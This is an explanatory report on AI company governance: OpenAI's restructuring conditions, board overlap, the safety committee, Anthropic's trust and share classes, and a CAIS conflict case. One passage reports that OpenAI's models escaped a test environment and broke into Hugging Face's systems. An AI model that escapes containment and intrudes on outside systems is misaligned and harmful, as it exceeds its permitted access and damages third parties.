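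Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Molo plans to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn a jury's factual findings. Even if the appeal succeeded, a new trial would centre on the purpose of Musk's donations and on OpenAI's move into business, so a court might never have to decide whether recusal is enough when it comes after recommending the deal.

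### Questions from Congress and the states

Ten days before the verdict, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest. In the letter (House Oversight Committee, 2026), he asked for a briefing from the officer who oversees OpenAI's audit committee, all documents about that committee since 2015, and every past and present conflict-of-interest policy for directors and officers. The deadline was 22 May. The letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI had no legal duty to comply.

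Comer wanted to ensure that nobody diverts charitable donations to raise the value of a director's or executive's other companies. The Helion proposal only partly fits that description, because the $500 million would have come from OpenAI's company, whose money comes from investors and customers. The nonprofit would have been harmed mainly as a part-owner of that company. The request for the policies still makes sense, because they would show what Altman had to disclose and when he had to leave a discussion.

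On 12 May ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, to examine OpenAI's documents before the company sells shares to the public. They wrote that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions". The SEC declined to comment. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, were not among the ten.

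### What a stock market listing would reveal

A private company can keep its deals with insiders largely to itself, but a listed company must follow Item 404 of Regulation S-K, an SEC rule. It requires the company to describe any deal worth more than $120,000 in which a director, a senior executive, a large shareholder or a close relative of any of them has a material interest. The company must give the person's name, the nature of the interest and the amount. A company that is going public has to cover roughly the last three years.

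The rights to buy Helion's power would almost certainly qualify as a related-party deal. OpenAI would have to disclose what it had agreed to pay and what Altman's interest was. The rule also requires a company to describe how it reviews such deals, which standards it applies and who applies them, and to identify any deal that skipped the usual review. This would make public much of what OpenAI has kept private about its conflict policy. The main stock exchanges also require an audit committee or another group of independent directors to review these deals.

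But several of Altman's interests fall outside the rule. It generally exempts an insider whose only interest is a seat on the other company's board, as with Merge Labs, or a stake of less than 10%. The $3.2 million holding in Cerebras would surely be exempt. Even a $600 million holding can be exempt, since it is less than 10% of any company worth more than $6 billion. The rule also covers only deals that a company has made or is still proposing. The $500 million investment in Helion and the approach to Stoke Space would probably not appear, because OpenAI dropped them. SoftBank's investment in Helion probably wouldn't appear either, because OpenAI wasn't a party to it.

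OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. It hadn't decided on the timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026 and said OpenAI is "not in a rush". The SEC's staff can read the draft, but OpenAI doesn't have to publish it until 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

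## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring: conditions on two boards with the same members

Since October 2025, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of OpenAI's company, which is now a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit along with shareholders' interests. At first, eight of the Foundation's nine directors also sat on the PBC's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring on conditions. Directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security, and at least two Foundation directors must stay off the PBC's board. OpenAI named the second such director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline for doing so. The Foundation's other nine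 directors sit on both boards.

### Shares, appointments and vetoes

OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company and left the nonprofit to make grants. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) credits her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, with prompting a change of plan. By May 2025, OpenAI (2025) had assured Bonta in a letter that the nonprofit would stay in control.

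Under the final terms, the Foundation received 26% of the company's ordinary shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the rest. The Foundation also holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them. New share sales can reduce the Foundation's 26% stake but not its power to appoint directors.

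The other shareholders can remove directors too. Two advocacy groups and a former OpenAI employee run Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring. According to its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, but shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. While the Foundation holds 26% of the shares, removing a director against its wishes would require about 90% of the remaining shares, and the Foundation would then choose the replacement.

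Clause 7 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the Foundation's written approval before the PBC changes its mission or its governance guidelines, sells its main assets, or weakens the Class N shares. Clause 19 requires the Foundation to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, or a material cut in its own rights.

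The notice gives Bonta's office time to go to court, and the office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but it can't veto a deal. Clause 19 also doesn't cover deals with insiders, so OpenAI could buy power from Helion, the fusion company in which Sam Altman has a large stake, without giving this notice.

### A price agreed by directors on both sides

In the restructuring itself, the nonprofit's interests conflicted with those of investors. The nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the 2019 caps on investors' returns. In exchange, it received the 26% stake and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

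Some invented figures show what was at stake. Suppose the caps had limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total, and the nonprofit had also owned 2% of the company, as news reports suggested in 2023. If OpenAI turned out to be worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have had $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. At $10 trillion, it would have had about $9 trillion under the old terms, but only $2.6 trillion plus the warrant under the new ones. Leaving out the warrant, the two arrangements break even at roughly $1.35 trillion, so the new terms leave the nonprofit better off if OpenAI has ordinary success but worse off if it has the enormous success that the caps were meant for.

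According to OpenAI, the nonprofit's directors approved the terms unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers. All but one of these directors, including Altman, then also served on the PBC's board. Altman held no shares, but he had to raise money, and the newsletter Obsolete reported that OpenAI had told California that its nonprofit governance had put off many potential investors.

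Jennings hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis. As attorney general, she was acting for the charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. An adviser working for her didn't depend on the directors for its next job, so its advice was more credible than another opinion commissioned by the board. Under *Oberly v. Kirby*, her decision not to object in effect ratified the deal.

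Outsiders can't easily check the price, because OpenAI didn't disclose how many shares the warrant could provide. Jennings's other conditions are nearly the same as California's.

### Safety decisions for the mission alone

Clause 9 keeps the Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models, under the Foundation. The PBC must sign a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Under clause 11, the committee can halt a release even if it is permissible under OpenAI's own risk thresholds, and the Foundation must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's powers.

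Under Clause 8, the committee's members and the PBC's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

OpenAI's 2019 rule kept directors with a stake in the company out of the vote. Clause 8 instead lets directors with shares vote but requires them to disregard those shares. Whether they did so is very hard to check, though it is easy to check who voted. Not For Private Gain therefore urges the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, of how the committee reached its important decisions.

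The mission is also vague. It is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that because the mission doesn't mention safety, it "will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

A director could also cite the mission as a reason to consider money. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated that new investment might have reduced the Foundation's stake to 22.3% of a company worth $852 billion. If delaying a model cut the company's value by 1%, the Foundation's stake would lose about $1.9 billion. The director could argue that this money would have benefited humanity through medical research. Clause 8 ought to rule out this argument, because the Foundation is also a stockholder.

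But the argument will be tempting, because OpenAI uses a version of it to defend the restructuring. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote that the mission advances through both the business and the Foundation, and that the company's success will pay for the Foundation's philanthropy (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The warrant adds to the temptation, and *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that it could bias the committee towards speed when caution would serve the public better.

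Clause 8 is also limited to safety and security. On other matters, the PBC's directors may balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Not For Private Gain criticizes the clause for not covering lobbying. In most cases, the clause would also not cover a contract with one of Altman's companies.

OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions count as safety decisions, and the contract that gives the committee its approval right is not public. A decision about whether to delay a launch for more tests clearly counts, but a choice between giving scarce computing power to a new product or to safety research could be treated as a budget decision, although it might affect safety more.

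### The second director

Clause 10 requires the committee's chair to be a Foundation director who isn't on the PBC's board. The chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, owes no duty to the company's shareholders. He may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as the PBC's directors. He should therefore be better informed than the directors who learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

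The clause applies only to the chair. Inside Philanthropy lists Adam D'Angelo as a member of the committee. He also sits on the PBC's board and runs Quora, an OpenAI customer.

Clause 14 required that, within a year, a second OpenAI director serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had said that a Foundation director would "transition" to this role, which suggested that someone would leave the PBC's board. Instead, the OpenAI Foundation announced in July 2026 that David Vélez, CEO of the Latin American bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, CEO of the American bank BNY, would join both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took this as a sign that OpenAI was preparing to go public.

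The OpenAI Foundation then appointed Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, which satisfies Delaware's version of the condition because it requires at least two directors who don't serve on that board. The purpose of California's version is to have a second director loyal only to the Foundation, and a newcomer who never sat on the PBC's board fulfills it at least as well as someone who did. A strict reader might still object that California's version refers to a "current" Foundation director, and Christiano had no seat when OpenAI signed.

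Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), he wrote when he joined the board that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the near future, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A director who publicly criticizes the company on joining is unlikely to approve its plans automatically.

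He also brought a conflict as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. The Foundation's announcement says he will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal covers other companies' models because a harsh evaluation of a competitor could help OpenAI, but it also means the government can't use one of its leading experts for much of the work he knows best.

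The Foundation has eleven directors, so a majority is six. To replace a member of the PBC's board, Kolter and Christiano, the two Foundation directors who aren't on it, would need the votes of four who are.

Clause 21 requires the nine directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on the duties they owe to each. The PBC's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so an employee of the company helps teach the charity's directors when they should oppose the company. Even good training can only help directors notice which role they are in, not show them how to negotiate when they are on both sides.

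Clause 13 could require that. The PBC must give the Foundation, for free, whatever staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, the Foundation has a far better deal than the WordPress Foundation has with Automattic. But everyone on the PBC's board also sits on the Foundation's, so the two boards seem unlikely to disagree.

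### Who decides which directors are independent

Clause 15 requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. However, the PBC's own board decides who meets this standard.

The table shows the directors after Christiano's appointment, with the business ties that Not For Private Gain listed shortly before it.

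| Foundation director | On the PBC's board | Business tie |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Runs OpenAI and invests in its suppliers and partners |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, a customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | Yes | Runs Nubank, a customer |
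| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | Observer | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | Observer | Appointed after the list |

The PBC has nine directors and needs five who are independent. If only employment counts against a director, eight qualify. If all the listed ties count, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman qualify, and OpenAI is in breach of clause 15. To comply, the board must classify as independent at least two of the five outsiders who have business ties. Even if directors are recused from decisions about their own independence, most of those who remain have ties too, and a strict ruling on one director with ties to a customer would make it harder to find the next one independent.

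These ties differ in strength. Nubank has more than 135 million customers and BNY is one of the oldest financial companies in the US, so neither depends on OpenAI for its survival. Sierra is more exposed, so a price increase or a delayed release would affect Taylor much more than Vince. A board could reasonably decide that Vince is independent and Taylor is not. But Taylor chairs both boards, which makes it awkward for his colleagues to decide that he isn't independent.

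How the board defines independence also affects how OpenAI handles Altman's conflicts. Clause 16 requires the PBC to have conflict-of-interest policies and three committees made up only of independent directors, covering audit and risk, pay, and nominations. OpenAI's audit committee is responsible for reviewing Altman's interests. If the board applies a loose test of independence, directors who do business with OpenAI can judge whether Altman's companies may do the same. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the three committees exist or of who sits on them.

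Another weak point is that clause 15 excludes employees but not people who may soon become employees, such as a director who hopes for a job at the company. Fidji Simo sat on the nonprofit's board while it pursued the restructuring, then became an OpenAI executive.

The memorandum doesn't require a majority of the Foundation's directors to be independent, and it doesn't bar foundation-only directors from owning shares in the company. It separates seats on the two boards but leaves most questions about money to OpenAI's unpublished conflict policies.

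### What the safety committee has done

The best public evidence of the committee's work is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is evidence that the committee uses its power, though he didn't say publicly which models it delayed, for how long or why.

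Later events are harder to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain, drawing on reports by OpenAI and others, says that about 700 AI agents took part and that OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible.

OpenAI's staff had missed chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and by 7 July OpenAI had patched the server and resumed testing. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, but it has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

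Clause 8 probably wouldn't have helped here. It governs what directors may consider, but employees let the test continue, and the decision never reached the directors. OpenAI employees commonly own shares, so these employees may have had a conflict of interest, though nobody has shown that money influenced them.

In late September OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent in completing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", and Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributed the decision to concerns among the company's researchers. The delay suggests that OpenAI will sometimes put caution ahead of sales, although the company also had commercial and political reasons to be careful, since the delay came after the Hugging Face attack and a day before AI executives were due to meet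 President Trump. It isn't clear what part the committee played in the decision.

The committee consists of part-time directors. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, including a finance chief and an operations director who had been an early member of OpenAI. It was also looking for an executive director, but by September it still had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain could find no sign by then that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although clause 13 would let it ask for some.

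Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the Foundation's grants for AI resilience, or protection against AI risks. Some of the most useful research in that area could expose dangers in OpenAI's models. If Zaremba still has shares in the company, he has a financial reason to fund other research instead, and the full board may never review such a grant.

Taylor's testimony doesn't suggest that he expects the Foundation to supervise the company closely. He called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He may have meant only that the PBC employs the safety researchers, which is true, but under the memorandum the Foundation has to check the PBC's decisions.

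### Is the charity in control?

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, thinks the conditions change little. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, it had asked both attorneys general to reject the plan, arguing that OpenAI had functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. On the day the restructuring closed, Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, said in *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’* that the nonprofit was at the company's "beck and call". He also called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

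The nonprofit has exercised some control over the company. Its board dismissed Altman in 2023, though he was soon reinstated, and its safety committee has delayed model releases. The delays are more encouraging, but without details, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they hurt the business.

In 2025, Not For Private Gain judged the outcome far better than OpenAI's first plan but clearly worse than the old structure, in which the nonprofit managed the company directly. Its main worry was the overlap between the two boards, because the power to appoint directors means little if the people who hold it are loyal mainly to the company. By September 2026 it rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on basing safety decisions only on the mission, on director independence and on resources for the Foundation. Opponents of the restructuring made these ratings and based them partly on OpenAI's silence,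 so they are better read as questions for the attorneys general than as findings.

OpenAI says it deliberately has directors serve on both boards "to avoid fragmented governance" and so that the mission and the business advance together. This argument has some merit, because a separate board that depended on the company for information could end up as poorly informed as the directors of 2023. But Kolter gets the information as an observer, without a seat on the PBC's board, which weakens the argument. OpenAI could offer the same arrangement to more directors.

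Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the overlap matters less because directors owe a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. Under the memorandum, disputes between California and OpenAI go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. No one else is a party to it, so users, donors and former employees must rely on Bonta, Jennings and their successors. Under clause 18, Foundation directors must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year and senior PBC staff every quarter, but what they discuss is not public.

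## Anthropic: trustees without shares who appoint directors

Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, keeps its board separate from the trustees who oversee it, whereas most directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board they are meant to supervise. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, and the trustees may have no financial stake in the company. The seven founders control the other three seats. Two founders sit on the board, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. The founders therefore can't choose most of the directors who supervise them. But they helped to choose the first trustees, and the agreement that governs the trust isn't public. By one reading of Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

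### One share for the trust and one for the founders

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors who would balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit "at key junctures", when its decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. In 2023 Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, for the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which the number of directors the trustees could elect rose in stages. The trust now holds a single Class T share, which has no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board.

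Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, when investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). According to the prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders jointly hold another special share, Class F. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Like the trust's share, it has no claim on profits.

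The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At the offering price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion. If delaying a model for more safety tests cut the share price by 1%, each founder would lose about $200 million, while a trustee would lose nothing.

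All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Once they have done so, the same delay would cost each of them about $40 million. They still have an interest in the price of the shares they plan to donate, since a higher price gives them more money for causes they care about. The pledge also doesn't reduce their power, because the Class F share keeps 50.1% of the votes however few ordinary shares they own. The Class F share lapses only if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it.

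### The trustees and their choices

The trust is meant to have five trustees. In late October 2026 it had four:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who also advises the US government on defence and technology.

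Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Anthropic says they do this "in consultation with Anthropic", so the founders can give their views but cannot vote. The founders had more influence at the start, when they helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that this early role could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

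The trust was slow to use its power. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check* (2026), an automated check of an earlier company charter, dates the last expansion of the trust's appointment rights to November 2024. Anthropic did not announce that the trust's appointees were a majority of the board until April 2026, about 17 months later. The appointees were Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By early October, Kreps was no longer on the board, and one of the trust's four seats was vacant.

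When the board is full, the trust's appointees can outvote the other directors four to three. With one of their seats empty, the board could split three to three, and loops found that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. Dario Amodei could therefore have had the deciding vote on whether to delay one of his own company's models. The trustees can prevent this by filling their seats promptly.

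### How this differs from recusal

Recusal works only if somebody notices the conflict. At Anthropic the founders can stay and vote, and the safeguard is that they don't choose most of the other directors. This suits permanent conflicts. Nearly every important decision at Anthropic affects the value of the founders' shares, so a chief executive who withdrew from all of them couldn't do the job.

The trustees don't replace the founders as decision-makers, however. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can choose directors and give advice. If Anthropic's managers never bring a risky launch to the board, the directors chosen by the trust won't get to vote on it, just as OpenAI's directors had no vote on the launch of ChatGPT.

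It is also unclear who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has written authority to halt a release. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, and the trust appointed both of its members, Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

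Anthropic still needs recusal for particular deals and for personal matters. Daniela Amodei chairs the board that supervises her brother, so neither of them would be disinterested in a vote on his pay. The trust's appointees make it easier for both to recuse themselves, because enough other directors remain to decide. The same would be true if Anthropic wanted to buy from a company that a founder partly owned. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, would require independent directors to review the purchase, but the trustees would have no vote on it.

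In one respect, the trust has made it easier for a founder to gain influence over the board. Because the trust elects most directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent nominating and governance committee. Reuters found that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. She can't use the seat to block the trustees' choices. But such committees normally look for board candidates and review governance rules, and a founder has a personal interest in both.

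### Ties and information

The ban on financial stakes applies to trustees while they serve. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). His move raises the same concern as the moves from board to management at Mozilla and OpenAI, though there is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. Requiring trustees to wait two or three years after leaving the trust before taking a job at Anthropic would reduce the problem.

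Anthropic's charitable money could create another tie between trustees and the company or its founders. The company has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a fund that will donate to philanthropic organisations, among other things. The founders' pledges could add more than $110 billion. Shah and Fontaine own no Anthropic shares, but both run nonprofits that could one day ask for grants from the fund or from a founder. A rule that counts only shares would not cover these grants, so the trust would also need to bar them or make trustees disclose any request.

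The trustees' knowledge of the company is harder to assess. The lawyers' 2023 account says the trust gets advance notice of certain important actions. An earlier charter required five calendar days' notice for one of these, the sale or transfer of at least half the voting power, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the LessWrong forum. Five days is very little time for part-time trustees who may need to hire their own advisers. OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice of a change of control.

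Even if they were notified of a sale, the trustees would still depend on the directors and staff to tell them whether a model was safe. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees can still ask good questions and choose directors who know more than they do, but trustees with more technical knowledge would be better able to notice when a reassuring answer was wrong.

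### Who can overrule the trustees

The 2023 design included what Anthropic calls a "failsafe", which let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Another LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised the concern that the unpublished details might leave the trust with no real power.

Outsiders have tried to work out these details from the company's charters. Longterm Wiki found that the charter it checked required 85% of the voting power to change the trust, or approval by another route that began with 75% of the founders' own voting shares. The charter that loops read in October 2026 gave shareholders no way to override the trust, so loops concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published.

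The stock market listing changed who could use a failsafe. Public shareholders have at most 49.9% of the general votes, so if an 85% threshold still applied to those votes, they couldn't reach it without the founders, and the founders would need about 70% of the remaining votes. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving the founders an easier route, which is to overrule the trust together with the employees. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which votes only on limited matters, and they would presumably take part through those shares.

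If Mowshowitz is right, two groups with money at stake can together defeat the safeguard. The employees might refuse, especially if they joined Anthropic for its mission. But OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman in 2023, when a share sale was at risk. Anthropic's founders could also be persuasive, since they run the company and know far more about it than the trustees do. The trust is a stronger check on a founder who has lost the staff's confidence than on founders whose staff agree with them that a delay would be a mistake.

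Even so, the trust's appointees are safer from removal than the Automattic directors who opposed Matt Mullenweg. Only the trust elects its four appointees, so Anthropic's founders can't use their 50.1% to replace them. The founders would first have to overrule the trust, probably in public.

### The Ben & Jerry's objection

Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the trustees' lack of a stake is itself a danger. They call people like the trustees "self-appointed mission guardians" who can override investors. Shareholders can't replace these guardians in the ordinary way, and a company can't reward them for success because benefit to humanity is harder to measure than profit. Critics usually conclude that such guardians will do too little, since the company needs investors' money and has to keep its founders and staff happy.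 Fried and Reiter accept that risk but add that guardians may also do too much and harm both the investors and the mission.

Their main evidence is the case of Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed that the Ben & Jerry's board would be controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission" and integrity, while Unilever controlled finances and operations. For about 20 years the two sides settled their disputes in private.

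In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it wouldn't renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors considered sales there inconsistent with the social mission. Opponents of the decision boycotted both companies, and the directors and Unilever went to court. Several US states divested from Unilever. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the divestments by state pension funds at almost $1 billion. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and that its chief executive resigned.

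The directors had tried to end the Israeli licensee's sales of the ice cream. Their attempt instead helped make those sales permanent, because in 2022 Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble". They see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Altman, which put investors at risk and ended with his return and the departure of safety researchers.

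The paper discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses. That doesn't make its history wrong, but the history supports weaker conclusions than the paper draws. Two companies are a very small sample, and a company as large as Unilever can lose billions in market value for many reasons. The Ben & Jerry's directors also failed partly because they had too little power. They could announce a boycott, but Unilever controlled the business and could arrange the sales without them. Anthropic has no parent company that could do this to its board.

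The trustees are also further from the decisions, since a trustee with a pet cause would have to find directors willing to act on it. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), those directors couldn't ignore its shareholders, but they would still have a lot of discretion. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer even if they thought him the wrong owner, whereas a PBC could have considered other factors. Directors need that discretion to put safety ahead of profit, but it also makes a bad decision harder to challenge.

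Fried and Reiter have identified a real gap in the trustees' incentives, but shares would be a poor way to fill it. Trustees paid in shares would care more about the share price, as the founders already do, and would no longer be disinterested when a safety measure threatened it. It would be better to make them more accountable for their work. They could publish the trust agreement, explain each appointment, and report every year on which risks they had raised with the board.

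Fried and Reiter think Anthropic has so far avoided double trouble, perhaps because a supermajority of stockholders can remove its trustees. They call this a "kill switch" and accept that it makes the trustees more likely to do too little. They wrote in May 2026, before the prospectus showed how many votes the founders would have. If the founders and employees now control the kill switch, it protects outside investors less than Fried and Reiter suppose and gives the trustees more reason to avoid a fight with the founders.

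For Anthropic, doing too little therefore seems the greater risk. The trust took more than a year to fill its majority of board seats, one of which was empty again within six months, and there is no public example of its directors overruling a founder. Competition also discourages restraint. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to take any business that a guarded company gives up, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down its frontier research unless the whole industry does. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

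## Center for AI Safety and FutureHouse: founders of AI nonprofits who also started companies

The AI security company Gray Swan announced nine days after its July 2024 launch that its co-founder Dan Hendrycks would give up all his shares. Hendrycks also ran the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit whose sister organisation was lobbying for an AI safety bill in California, and critics said the bill would bring Gray Swan customers. The founders of FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, spun out a company called Edison Scientific in 2025 and held roles at both. They promised "strict controls" on conflicts of interest, but they haven't said what Edison gave FutureHouse for its technology or who approved the terms on FutureHouse's behalf.

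### A safety bill and a testing company

The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes and let outside auditors check their compliance. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it, and the CAIS Action Fund was one of three co-sponsors. Federal law limits how much a charity like CAIS may lobby, which is partly why the Action Fund exists. The fund's 2024 tax return, republished by the data website Siviq, shows $501,237 in lobbying fees. Hendrycks was the fund's unpaid president, and he testified for the bill before a state legislative committee on 2 July 2024.

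Gray Swan launched two weeks later with products that included Shade, a tool for testing AI models. Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication, argued that Hendrycks had helped shape a bill that would create a market and that he owned part of a company that could serve it. If Gray Swan's tests became the industry standard, he would also gain power over how regulators judged AI models.

Hendrycks replied that the bill called for the kind of audit an accounting firm does, in which the auditor would check whether a developer had done what it promised, not whether its tests were good enough. He said Gray Swan didn't plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that an accounting firm would still need test data, which a tool like Shade could supply.

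Pirate Wires was probably right about demand, since a law that makes developers account for their safety tests should help companies that sell testing tools, no matter who signs the audit. But this is weak evidence about why Hendrycks supported the bill. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also backed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. One of its main opponents, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has its own investments in AI. The Action Fund's policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the fund had given technical advice while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions.

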